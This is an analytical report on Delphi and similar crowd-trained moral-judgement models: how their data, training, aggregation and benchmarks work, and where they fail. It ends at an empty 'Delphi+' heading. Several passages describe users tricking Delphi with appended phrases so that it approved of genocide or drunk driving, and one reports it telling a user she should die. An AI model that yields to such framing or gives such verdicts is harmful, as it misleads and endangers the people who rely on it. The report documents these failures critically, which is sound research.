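# Machine-ethics systems trained on crowd-sourced moral judgements: scope limits and misuse in high-stakes decisions

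## What a crowd-trained moral-judgement model is

A moral-judgement model is an AI system that takes a description of a situation and outputs a predicted moral judgement on it. A crowd-trained model learns from many people's answers to moral questions, then judges cases that nobody has judged before. Work on such models belongs to machine ethics, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) describes as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy, with an emphasis on building machines that could act ethically by themselves.

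The best-known of these models is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online on 14 October 2021 together with a paper, *Delphi* (2021). Anyone could type a situation into the website and get a short verdict such as "it's good" or "it's okay". Delphi classed both ignoring a phone call and mowing the lawn at night as rude. It also handled some changes of context that tripped other language models. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published in Nature Machine Intelligence, gives the example of killing a bear. Delphi judged this wrong, but okay if done to save a child, and wrong if done to please a child. The institute meant the site mainly for AI researchers, but according to GeekWire it drew three million queries within a few weeks.

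Many of those queries were attempts to get bad judgements from the model, and this was easy to do. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi* (2021) collected examples. The model judged drunk driving wrong, but approved of having a few beers while driving when the query added "because it hurts no-one". It approved of genocide when the query added "if it makes everyone happy", and judged standing still rude when the query added "without apologizing". It also approved a white supremacist slogan and rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, in the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, tried different sums for a parent's Christmas shopping. The model judged $15,000 and $15 million okay, but $15 billion wasteful.

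Delphi answered comic queries and questions about life and death in the same tone. According to The Japan Times (2021), Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked it about killing one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100, and no for saving 101. A software developer asked whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family. The model's answer was that she should, according to a New York Times report reproduced in CUNY Academic Commons' *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality*.

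By early November the institute had reportedly updated the software three times, and Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* found that the genocide question now got the answer "It's wrong". The site's wording had also changed from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". The AI Incident Database listed the release as *Incident 146* among harms that AI systems have allegedly caused. On 7 November, less than a month after the launch, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a rebuttal of the whole approach. Mike Cook had already gone further in a Twitter post quoted in AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*. He wrote that no working version of such a system is possible, so fixing the bad answers would miss the point.

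Some commentators were hostile, but the philosopher Patricia Churchland was somewhat impressed, though she observed that a human ethicist would have asked for more information before giving a judgement. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* was also favourable, but its headline overstates the result. The 90 per cent figure is how often people agreed with the model's answers, and most of the cases were nothing like dilemmas in the ordinary sense.

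### The basic terms

Delphi's verdicts come from crowd labels, which are judgements that paid or volunteer respondents give on short written situations. Suppose three people read about someone who ignores a friend's phone call. Two call it rude and one calls it fine. The rule that combines their answers into one is called the aggregation. *Delphi* used a majority vote among its three raters, which here would give the answer "rude" with no record that one person disagreed.

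The label "rude" can be read as a descriptive or a normative claim. A descriptive claim states what some group of people judges to be right or wrong, for example that most of the Americans surveyed think it rude to mow the lawn at 3 a.m. A normative claim states what is right or wrong, or what someone ought to do, for example that people shouldn't mow the lawn at 3 a.m. The institute's official position was always the descriptive one. In *Ask Delphi*, Downes (2021) quotes the site's description of itself three days after launch as "a computational model for descriptive ethics". Jiang and colleagues state that they trained the model to predict the judgements of US participants and did not design it to prescribe a moral truth.

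The output's wording is a problem because it reads as a normative claim. "It's rude" omits the qualification "most of our respondents would say", and a reader who never saw the paper has no reason to supply it. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist writing in Nautilus, found a case where a good prediction of people's responses would be bad guidance. For a fecal transplant, which can effectively treat disease, the model returned "It's disgusting". That is a good prediction of what people would say, but it is useless to a patient, or worse, since the model also rated doing something disgusting as wrong.

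The claimed domain of a model is the set of situations and uses for which its developer says people may rely on the output. Delphi's was hard to determine. On the website, it was "a variety of everyday situations". In December 2021, after the controversy over Delphi, the institute's newsletter, AI2 (2021), still presented the model as able to suggest moral judgements about "any situation a user describes". The New York Times reported that its creators hoped for an ethical framework that developers could install in any online service, robot or vehicle. Mowing lawns falls within all three descriptions, but Austerweil's question about killing falls within the newsletter's and arguably outside the website's.

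A model can abstain, or refuse to answer, when it rates a query as uncertain or the query lies outside its claimed domain, much as a good kitchen scale shows an error when somebody stands on it. Delphi did not work that way at launch. The Verge compared it to a Magic 8-Ball, the toy that has an answer for everything, and thought this was much of its appeal. Abstaining also has drawbacks. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss the view that a machine should not act autonomously where people have reached no consensus on the ethical choice. They reply that declining to act is also a decision with moral weight, and that it gives up whatever good the machine might have done.

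A decision aid is a system whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. When software ranks job applications and a manager picks whom to interview, the software is a decision aid because the manager formally makes the choice, even if they never look below the top five. Delphi's verdicts could also be used without a person making the decision. An outside programmer published *delphi-ai*, a small npm package, now broken, that let other people's software fetch verdicts from the Delphi demo. If a program acts on such a verdict without anyone reading it, the program is not using a decision aid in this sense.

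Dual use is the possibility that work done for a benign purpose also serves a harmful or military one. A filter that learns to catch insults in a chat room can learn from other examples to catch complaints about the government. The release paper had a paragraph on this concern. Military interest in machine ethics is older than Delphi and quite open. Armasuisse, a Swiss defence agency, paid for part of the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues through a government centre for drones and robotics.

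Two more terms come from that military side. A decision-maker attribute is a trait, such as risk aversion or fairness, to which developers steer a model's choices. If a cautious driver brakes at an amber light and another driver goes through, a model steered towards risk aversion should choose as the cautious driver does. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and customs that govern the conduct of armed conflict. It protects an ambulance collecting the wounded, whatever a sample of online workers would say. This makes it a top-down standard, a term explained further below with the case for building Delphi.

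### Three products that look alike

Delphi belongs to a type of model that Talat and colleagues describe as taking in arbitrary text and outputting a moral judgement about the situation in it. The user therefore decides what the question is, and the developer cannot know in advance what will be asked. Delphi had predecessors, since the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had already found 48 ethical machines in the literature, some with working implementations. Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines* with Colin Allen, introduced Delphi in the Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines* as the first serious effort at a machine that could make moral judgements. That is too strong if taken literally, but more plausible as a remark about the range of questions Delphi accepts.

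A learned choice rule is much narrower. The developer fixes one recurring choice and the features that may count in it, and people's votes settle only how much each feature counts. A school with too few places might ask parents to vote on pairs of imaginary applicants, and learn from the votes how many extra kilometres of distance a sibling at the school should outweigh. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, is the famous source of such votes. *Add values and stir*, a set of Stanford course notes, distinguishes systems that can learn the variables from those that learn only the weights. In the car example, the designer chooses age as a variable, and the votes determine how much weight to give to saving children over everyone else. Nobody can ask such a rule about a phone call, so it has a claimed domain almost by construction, though people may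 still object to applying it within that domain.

General chatbots also give moral opinions. Their developers train them on vast amounts of text and then adjust them towards answers that people find helpful and harmless, so a chatbot's moral opinion is not a prediction of what any particular group would say. Jiang and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, matched their crowd labels less often than Delphi did. This is unsurprising, because only Delphi had trained on such labels, and it doesn't show that the chatbots' opinions were worse. A chatbot can also ask the user for more information, an ability Churchland found lacking in Delphi. Chatbots matter here mostly because of their reach, as Jiang and colleagues note that millions of people already use them as decision aids.

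The three are easy to confuse because each can produce the same sentence. "You should save the child" might be a forecast of how American crowdworkers would answer, the result of adding up weights from a vote, or a chatbot's reply that doesn't reflect the views of any definite population. Evidence that one works is not evidence that another does. For example, a school that has tested its admissions rule on thousands of votes has learned nothing about whether a chatbot gives sound advice on schooling.

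### Why anyone builds one

Software already makes choices with moral consequences. Davies gives the example of a program that blocks a credit card because a purchase looks unusual. If the program is wrong, an honest customer can't pay. The release paper gives more examples, including screening résumés, approving loans and "even firing weapons". *Norms*, an earlier demo from the same laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI, makes the more modest and probably better case that AI systems miss basic norms that hardly anyone disputes. A developer can stop a program from bullying people online without first solving the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

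The other reason is that hand-written rules fail on unfamiliar cases. A top-down system applies principles fixed in advance, such as "always help your friends", which fails when a friend wants help spreading fake news. A bottom-up system learns moral patterns from many judged examples, and it may learn that helping is wrong in this case even though nobody wrote a rule saying so. Jiang and colleagues compare the top-down approach to early artificial intelligence, which tried to encode intelligence in logical rules and proved too brittle for the variety of the real world. They also point to cases in which two good rules conflict, such as lying to protect a loved one's feelings.

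Jiang and colleagues also argue that a top-down system gives power to whoever chooses its principles, usually a researcher. Learning from many people's views on simple, familiar cases leaves less room for the researcher's own values. This seems right as far as it goes, but they concede in the release paper that some value-laden choices remained, and those choices are large, since the institute picked both the situations and the workers who judged them. Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a model that only learns what people say will have ethical outputs only if it happens to get ethical inputs. Allen and Karlan complained that the release paper used the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" without mentioning two decades of earlier scholarship, including the arguments that neither approach is enough alone. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had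 reached much the same view, and favoured a hybrid in which principles correct what the model learns from the crowd.

The argument from consequences also has a gap, because the fact that a fraud detector can wrong a customer doesn't show that a moral-judgement model would help. The detector never produces a sentence such as "blocking the card of a woman who is buying groceries abroad" for the model to judge. A model like Delphi is useful where somebody has already put the choice into words. The applications that Jiang and colleagues report are mostly of that sort, such as keeping a player in a text-based game away from harmful actions or picking the more considerate of several sentences for a story. A mistake there results in a worse story. Decisions about loans or weapons involve facts that somebody must first condense into a sentence, and Delphi's record with "because it hurts no-one" suggests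 how much can depend on who writes that sentence.

Yejin Choi, who led the project, thought it irrational to see Delphi as a new moral authority. She told GeekWire that humans deal with one another in ethically informed ways all the time without becoming moral authorities. That fairly describes what the team intended, but the team had named the model after an oracle. Allen and Karlan worried less about the pranksters than about ordinary users, who might never encounter the model's flaws and might credit it with some moral authority. The developer who asked whether she should die did not need the institute to claim that Delphi was fit for such a question, because Delphi accepted the question and returned a verdict anyway.

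A developer controls what it says a moral-judgement model is for, which queries the model answers, and whether the answers read like survey results or rulings, but not what people ask. The rest of this report is therefore about what a developer may claim for such a model when a life depends on the answer.

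## How crowd answers become a trained model

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that each pair an everyday situation with a judgement on it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the release paper, explains that the collection combines five existing datasets and keeps their crowd labels unchanged. One of those labels, about changing plans, shows what happens to a person's answer before it reaches the model.

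### One rule about changing plans

The label began with a one-line situation, "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans", from Social Chemistry, by far the largest of the five datasets. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 such situations in *Social Chemistry 101*. About 32,000 are titles of posts in the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 are titles from r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are titles from the advice column Dear Abby. The researchers took only the titles of the Reddit posts, so the dataset omits any explanation the posters wrote underneath.

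A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then read the situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. The instructions were to explain the basics of social norms as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense on its own, combine a judgement with an action, and be fairly general. Forbes and colleagues give "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" as an example of a rule that is too specific.

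In our example, the judgement was "it's okay" and the action was changing plans if there's a good reason. The worker wrote a general rule that the poster's annoyance reminded them of, without judging whether the poster was right to be annoyed, and Delphi learned from that rule.

Next, a worker recorded on a form whether the action was good or bad, whether it was legal, how much social pressure people feel about it, and roughly what share of people would agree with the rule. Delphi's developers used the action, the situation, the wording of the judgement and a label of positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual). They do not list the estimated share of people who would agree among the fields they used.

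Templates then turned this one judgement into several training examples. The first is the action alone. The second is a question, "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" The third adds the poster's situation to the action, and the fourth asks whether changing plans is "good, given getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans". All four have the answer "It's okay". The developers also varied the grammar, punctuation and capitals so that the model would cope with untidy typing. Some results are odd, such as "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?", which was made from "I used the food with permission" in another dataset.

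These examples train Delphi's free-form mode, in which a user describes a situation and gets back a class and a short phrase. In the yes/no mode, the user enters a whole claim and gets back agreement or disagreement. To train this mode, the developers reused the rules of thumb and had software produce their opposites. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "Yes, it's ok". The software changed "okay" to "wrong" to make a second claim, which has the answer "No, it's ok".

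### The five datasets

The other four datasets are much smaller, and each was labelled differently. For Moral Stories, workers started from a Social Chemistry rule and wrote a seven-sentence story with one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it. For Social Bias Frames, workers marked whether social media posts were offensive or lewd. ETHICS contains short descriptions of clear-cut everyday behaviour, each labelled right or wrong. For Scruples, workers picked the less ethical of two actions taken from r/AmItheAsshole.

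| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | A worker's judgement on the action in a rule of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Whether the worker wrote the action as the moral or the immoral one |
| Scruples | 28,296 | A choice between two actions, reversed to give the more acceptable one |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | "Bad" if workers found the post offensive or lewd |
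| ETHICS | 20,948 | A right-or-wrong label on a clear-cut case |

Social Chemistry supplies about 87 per cent of the Norm Bank. Moral Stories is the strangest source, because its labels record what workers were assigned to write. If the task was to write an immoral action, the Norm Bank stores that action as bad. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the developers took the wording of the answers from their own list, so phrases such as "It's good" are not the respondents' words. ETHICS also deliberately excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The Norm Bank was never purely bottom-up, in that the developers included Social Bias Frames to counter prejudice and acknowledge that equity goals can guide the choice of examples.

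The 1.7 million examples come from a much smaller number of human judgements. If every Social Chemistry action appears in all four free-form versions, that dataset's 971,620 free-form examples come from about 243,000 actions. The yes/no examples reuse the same rules. Applying the same arithmetic to the other datasets brings the total to roughly 320,000 judgements, each used about five times.

These judgements came from a narrow group of people. Jiang and colleagues describe them as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the US, but they had no direct access to the original workers and relied on what the earlier papers had reported. The public version of Social Chemistry includes no information about its workers, so Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, had to ask its creators for the workers' age, gender and income. These workers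 all lived in the United States and did the work between November 2019 and May 2020.

### Training

Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Researchers had already trained T5-11B further on six tests of common sense to make a model called UNICORN. Delphi's developers started from UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on facts about the world. For example, judging whether it's all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires some information about what the socket would do to the child.

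Training then consists of giving the model a situation and adjusting its parameters so that the recorded judgement becomes more probable. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write the quantity that such training minimises as

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is the nth situation in the data, jₙ is the judgement recorded for it, and p is the probability that the model gives to that judgement. If the recorded answer is "it's okay" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the example adds about 2.3. Training therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, where a mistake means a departure from the recorded answer. The formula is not specific to moral judgements and could also train a model to predict people's food preferences.

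The developers adjusted the model 400,000 times, using 16 examples each time, which took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips. The finished model outputs both a class and a phrase, such as "negative" and "it's rude". The developers used the Scruples dataset to train a third mode, the relative mode, which takes two actions and picks the more acceptable one. They later wrote that comparing actions was not Delphi's intended use, and they removed this mode from the public demo.

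After the launch, Delphi's developers also trained a second version, Delphi+, using queries from people who had been trying to break the first. They selected 78,131 queries from the demo, most of them about gender, race, religion or other aspects of identity, and showed each one with Delphi's answer to at least three workers, who corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This is an easy way to find gaps in the data, but workers who see the machine's answer first may be more inclined to accept it.

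### What a single label hides

Suppose 60 per cent of people accept some act, such as reading a housemate's postcards, and a project labels it with the majority answer from three people chosen at random. All three accept the act with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The label is therefore "acceptable" with probability 0.648 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.352. About a third of the labels for acts with this level of acceptance would contradict what most people think.

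Asking more people only partly helps. If 60 per cent of people find an act acceptable, the majority label is "acceptable" 68 per cent of the time with five respondents and about 98 per cent with 101. But the label is the same whether 60 of the 101 accepted the act or all of them did, so a model trained on it cannot distinguish a disputed act from one that nobody minds.

The training formula can preserve a split in the answers. If the data held 100 separate answers to the postcard question, 60 of them "acceptable", the sum that training minimises would be smallest when the model gave "acceptable" a probability of 0.6. Talat and colleagues similarly write that such a model could at best give roughly the spread of answers that a poll of the same population would produce. The split disappears when a project stores only the majority answer. It can also disappear when the software shows the user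 only the most probable phrase.

Most of Delphi's training labels came from individuals rather than votes. Galarnyk and colleagues note that most Social Chemistry rules had a single annotator. Delphi's developers used majority votes among three workers later, to check a sample of its answers. On the postcard question, a single respondent would give the minority view 40 per cent of the time. This matters less if the data contain many similar questions, because the model can average over them. For an unusual situation with no similar examples in the data, the model's answer may depend on one person's judgement.

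Galarnyk and colleagues used a small part of Social Chemistry, 400 rules with 50 answers each, to measure how far workers agreed on what share of people would accept each rule. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was −0.032. The workers were guessing at other people's opinions, so this doesn't show that they disagreed about right and wrong. Alpha can also fall to about zero when nearly everybody picks the same option for every rule. Either way, one worker's guess would be little help in telling a disputed rule from an accepted one, so Delphi's developers may not have lost much by leaving such guesses out.

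The rules are also one-sided. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used the r/AmItheAsshole part of Social Chemistry, with situations such as asking someone at the gym to stop talking. Many situations had only a few rules, and in most cases these supported just one side. The researchers had to create the other side by replacing judgement words with their opposites. The original instructions probably contributed to this by barring workers from writing rules that merely inverted one another. The restriction was a sensible way to encourage variety, but it discouraged workers from recording that people might take either view.

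### Judgements that aren't moral, and missing context

Talat and colleagues object to the whole task on philosophical grounds, and they also argue that much of what Delphi learned is not morality. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad". That is good health advice, but drinking the milk is not unethical. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant, which is a medical matter, and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a matter of religious rules. It called cleaning a toilet with a national flag "indefensible", which is partly a political position.

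The word "should" is ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules require. Talat and colleagues count only the last as a possible ethical question.

Jiang and colleagues partly answer this by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions, and they included both on purpose. That is a reasonable defence for etiquette. Running a blender at 5 a.m. is both rude and inconsiderate to the neighbours, so it matters little which kind of rule it breaks. But the defence doesn't cover allergies. The developers could have separated such cases, because the Social Chemistry form had a field that distinguished morality from advice such as "It is good to eat when you are hungry", but that field isn't on the list of those used for Delphi either.

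The second complaint is that entries in the Norm Bank can lack context. "Stealing money if you are bored", for example, doesn't specify who is stealing, from whom or how much. Talat and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance which details a moral decision will depend on, so reducing situations to a line of text may bias the sample. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Short text can also be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of the developers' own examples for the relative mode, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

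The templates were meant to supply some context, and the examples from Moral Stories add a setting and an intention. This helps, but less than the number of examples suggests. In the changed-plans example, the worker judged a general rule. The template then added the poster's annoyance and kept the worker's answer, although nobody had judged whether the annoyance made a difference. A model trained on many such examples could learn that added context usually doesn't change the verdict, and so misjudge cases where one extra fact does change it.

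### Models that output several values

Some of Delphi's developers later built a model that doesn't have to reach a verdict. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) filtered 1.3 million queries that the public had typed into the Delphi demo down to 31,000 situations. They then had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, and state whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries. On lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

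A smaller model, Kaleido, was trained on ValuePrism to do the same for new situations. It generates 100 candidate considerations, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest for relevance and valence (whether the consideration supports or opposes the action). For driving at the maximum speed for the road, it listed efficiency in favour and safety against.

Kaleido can still produce a single verdict. It multiplies each consideration's relevance by its valence and adds up the results. In a simplified example, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and opposes the lie (−1), while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and supports it (+1). The sum is −0.1, which is slightly against lying. The user can see how close the result was and can give any value a weight of zero. Removing honesty this way changes the sum to +0.8. Users can't inspect or change Delphi's "it's bad" in this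 way, though Delphi was better at predicting the crowd labels it had trained on.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether Kaleido's uncertainty tracks human disagreement. They found that the model spread its probability more evenly over the possible verdicts for moral scenarios that other researchers had classed as ambiguous. It did the same for Social Chemistry rules that workers had expected fewer than half of people to accept. Delphi's training left out these estimates of agreement, but they were useful for testing Kaleido.

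The weakness of this design is that GPT-4 wrote the considerations and people only checked them. For 91 per cent of the entries in a sample, all three workers rated the entry as good, and they suggested a missing consideration only 0.35 per cent of the time. But it's easier to agree that honesty is relevant to lying than to decide how much it matters. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who thought a consideration relevant, so it can show that a question has several sides but not how many people take each one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training comes closer to predicting what GPT-4 would list than what a person would find relevant.

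A more direct approach is to ask a model how opinion divides. Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 general language models what share of people would agree with a rule, the same question the Social Chemistry workers had answered. The models had to pick one of five ranges, from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. Their answers depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers added descriptions of the options, the average distance between the answers of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the most common human answer rose from less than one step to about two and a half, out of a maximum of four. Every model came closest to the answers of people under 40, and eight of the 11 came closest to those of people earning $75,000 to $100,000. An estimate of how opinion divides is more informative than a single verdict, but users still need to know which people's opinions it reflects.

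### Delphi as a part of other systems

Delphi's output can also feed another program. For the story-writing use mentioned earlier, Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At each step GPT-2 proposed several next sentences, Delphi scored them, and the system kept the one rated most morally positive. Human raters found the resulting stories kinder and more considerate than those from GPT-2 alone, and no worse written. The test favoured Delphi, because the stories came from ROCStories, which had also supplied nearly a third of the situations in Social Chemistry.

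A person who reads "it's rude" can disagree, or wonder who was asked. The story program lacks these safeguards because it receives only a score, with no record of the American crowdworkers behind it or of how many of them would have objected. A mistake does little harm in a story, but any other program that took Delphi's scores would also lack these safeguards, including one that chose between real actions.

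Restrictions on access to the model limit such uses somewhat. The code page for *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, provides the training code to anyone, but researchers must fill in a form to get the Norm Bank and write to Jiang to get the trained model. Sorensen and colleagues likewise restrict Kaleido to research and warn against using it to police speech. Part of their funding came from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

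Delphi's developers also tried to correct it with a hybrid system that includes Delphi as a component. The system breaks a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, here "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and uses another language model to rephrase the query in several ways. It runs Delphi on the query, the parts and the rephrasings to get moral judgements, then adds others from hand-written rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".

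Some of these judgements contradict one another, so the system looks for the largest set that is consistent. It counts Delphi's judgement on the full query or a rephrasing three times as heavily as a judgement on part of the query or from a rule. The developers chose these weights by trying them on test cases. The system then takes a majority vote among the remaining judgements, with no people involved. In the genocide example, the final answer is negative.

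## What the test scores show and where they stop

Delphi's headline score is 92.8 per cent on Norm Bank examples held out of its training data. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the rate at which the model's predictions match the crowd labels, but their detailed tables suggest a different test. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of Delphi's answers to a random sample of 1,000 examples was plausible, and the majority decided. The workers accepted 91.2 per cent of the free-form answers and 94.3 per cent of the yes/no answers, which average to 92.8. This test is easier than matching a label, since a person who would have called an act "rude" may also accept "it's inconsiderate".

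Jiang and colleagues also had software compare Delphi's classes with the recorded ones. In the free-form mode, Delphi picked the right class out of positive, discretionary and negative 80.4 per cent of the time, or 93.5 per cent if positive and discretionary count as one class. The developers merged those two because the boundary between them is vague. Eating apples, for example, is good but also up to you. Merging them is fair if the aim is to check that the model doesn't approve of bad behaviour, but it hides the cases where Delphi confused "good" with "up to you". Those cases account for the 13-point gap between the scores, and the distinction matters to someone asking whether they ought to visit a sick aunt.

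A program that always gave the most common answer would score 66.1 per cent on the merged classes, so Delphi clearly learned something. But much of the test is easy. A smaller version of the model scored 86.9 per cent after training on 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 1,700 examples, and 93.2 per cent after training on all of it.

GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent with no examples from the Norm Bank in its prompt. GPT-3, an older and weaker model, scored 60.2 per cent without examples but 82.8 per cent with 30 of them. Since 30 examples were enough to lift GPT-3 above GPT-4, part of Delphi's lead probably comes from being trained on how the Norm Bank's workers label things. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) similarly suggests that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, does well on moral dilemmas with several possible answers only when its prompt includes worked examples.

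### How newer models do

The comparison with GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 500 items from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind the Norm Bank. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label of three human annotators on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of the items. These scores aren't directly comparable with Delphi's, because the researchers had removed many items that were too shallow to need moral judgement. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1 per cent of the time, so it is hard to say what a much higher score would mean.

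General models are also good at predicting average opinion. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Americans rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average rating. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96 per cent of the participants.

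The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who gave their own ratings and were not trying to guess anyone else's. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared norm. That is plausible for spitting in church, but less so for kissing at the cinema, where people may know the norm and dislike it. Still, these results did not require a model built specially for moral judgement.

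The models also made similar mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A user who checks one chatbot's moral judgement against another's therefore gets less reassurance than two independent judgements would give.

Scores depend heavily on the task. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), every model scored 100 per cent on Moral Stories, where the good and bad actions are easy to tell apart. Accuracy was 67 to 84 per cent on ETHICS and 30 per cent on Social Chemistry, the source of most of Delphi's training data. For Social Chemistry, the models had to apply labels from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care and loyalty. Delphi never had to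 do this, so the 30 per cent score isn't evidence that newer models are worse than Delphi.

### Changing the context

The Norm Bank test uses examples of the same kind as the training data. To test whether Delphi could handle new circumstances, its developers wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from simple acts and adding or changing details. For example, ignoring a friend's phone call is rude, but Delphi accepted it when the two had just had a fight. It also accepted mowing the lawn at night for someone living in the middle of nowhere.

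Delphi got 88.7 per cent of these right. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3, but they are comparing Delphi with GPT-3 given 30 examples in its prompt, which scored 72.6 per cent. With three examples, GPT-3 scored 75.4 per cent, so Delphi's lead over the best GPT-3 result was 13.3 points.

Delphi's developers also checked whether an added detail moved its judgement in the same direction as people's, and it always did. When the size of the change had to match as well, agreement fell to 74.5 per cent. The perfect score for direction is impressive, but the developers chose the details, and most were everyday complications, such as a broken mower or a pyjama party. Members of the public trying to trick the model soon found details that moved its judgement in the wrong direction.

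### Rights, customs and genocide

The developers tested Delphi for prejudice by pairing each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, which gave 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the prompts, or about 105.

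Delphi's errors were concentrated on certain groups. Its error rate was 6.07 per cent for identities defined by wealth or class, and poor, homeless and lower-class people were the worst affected. It also did badly on people from North Korea and from regions in conflict, including the Middle East. It made a few errors about wealthy and beautiful people, perhaps because writers usually mention such traits only to criticise privilege.

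When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. This suggests that some of the errors were about facts, since a person who denies that North Koreans have a certain right may mean that their government doesn't respect it. The developers acknowledge that the original wording invites answers about the world as it is, and that some errors may come from misunderstood language. But a few errors remained with "should", including some about homeless people.

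A low error rate on this probe is weak evidence of fairness. Agreement is the correct answer to most of the prompts, so a program that agreed with everything would score well. Delphi made no errors on the prompts about sexual orientation, yet the public demo had rated being straight as more acceptable than being gay. The probe covered only rights and included no such comparisons.

The evidence on other cultures consists of a handful of examples. Delphi classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which the developers count as correct. It wrongly classified the same greeting as okay in Qatar. It also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean and offensive.

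Other failures involve details that should make no difference. Delphi accepted drum practice at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It judged torturing a cat in secret to be cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" to be okay. It also judged genocide to be wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues think that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions can flip the verdict on a bad one. They also found that the Norm Bank under-represented trade-offs between costs and benefits, such as "mass genocide for greater good", which people rarely raise in the advice columns it draws on.

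*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that such failures don't count against crowdsourcing itself, because a model better at picking out the relevant details could avoid them. This is convincing for the cat and genocide examples, since presumably no worker approved of either. It is not convincing for eating with the left hand, where Delphi may have predicted quite accurately what its American respondents would say, and a better model trained on the same answers could make the same mistake.

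### Delphi+

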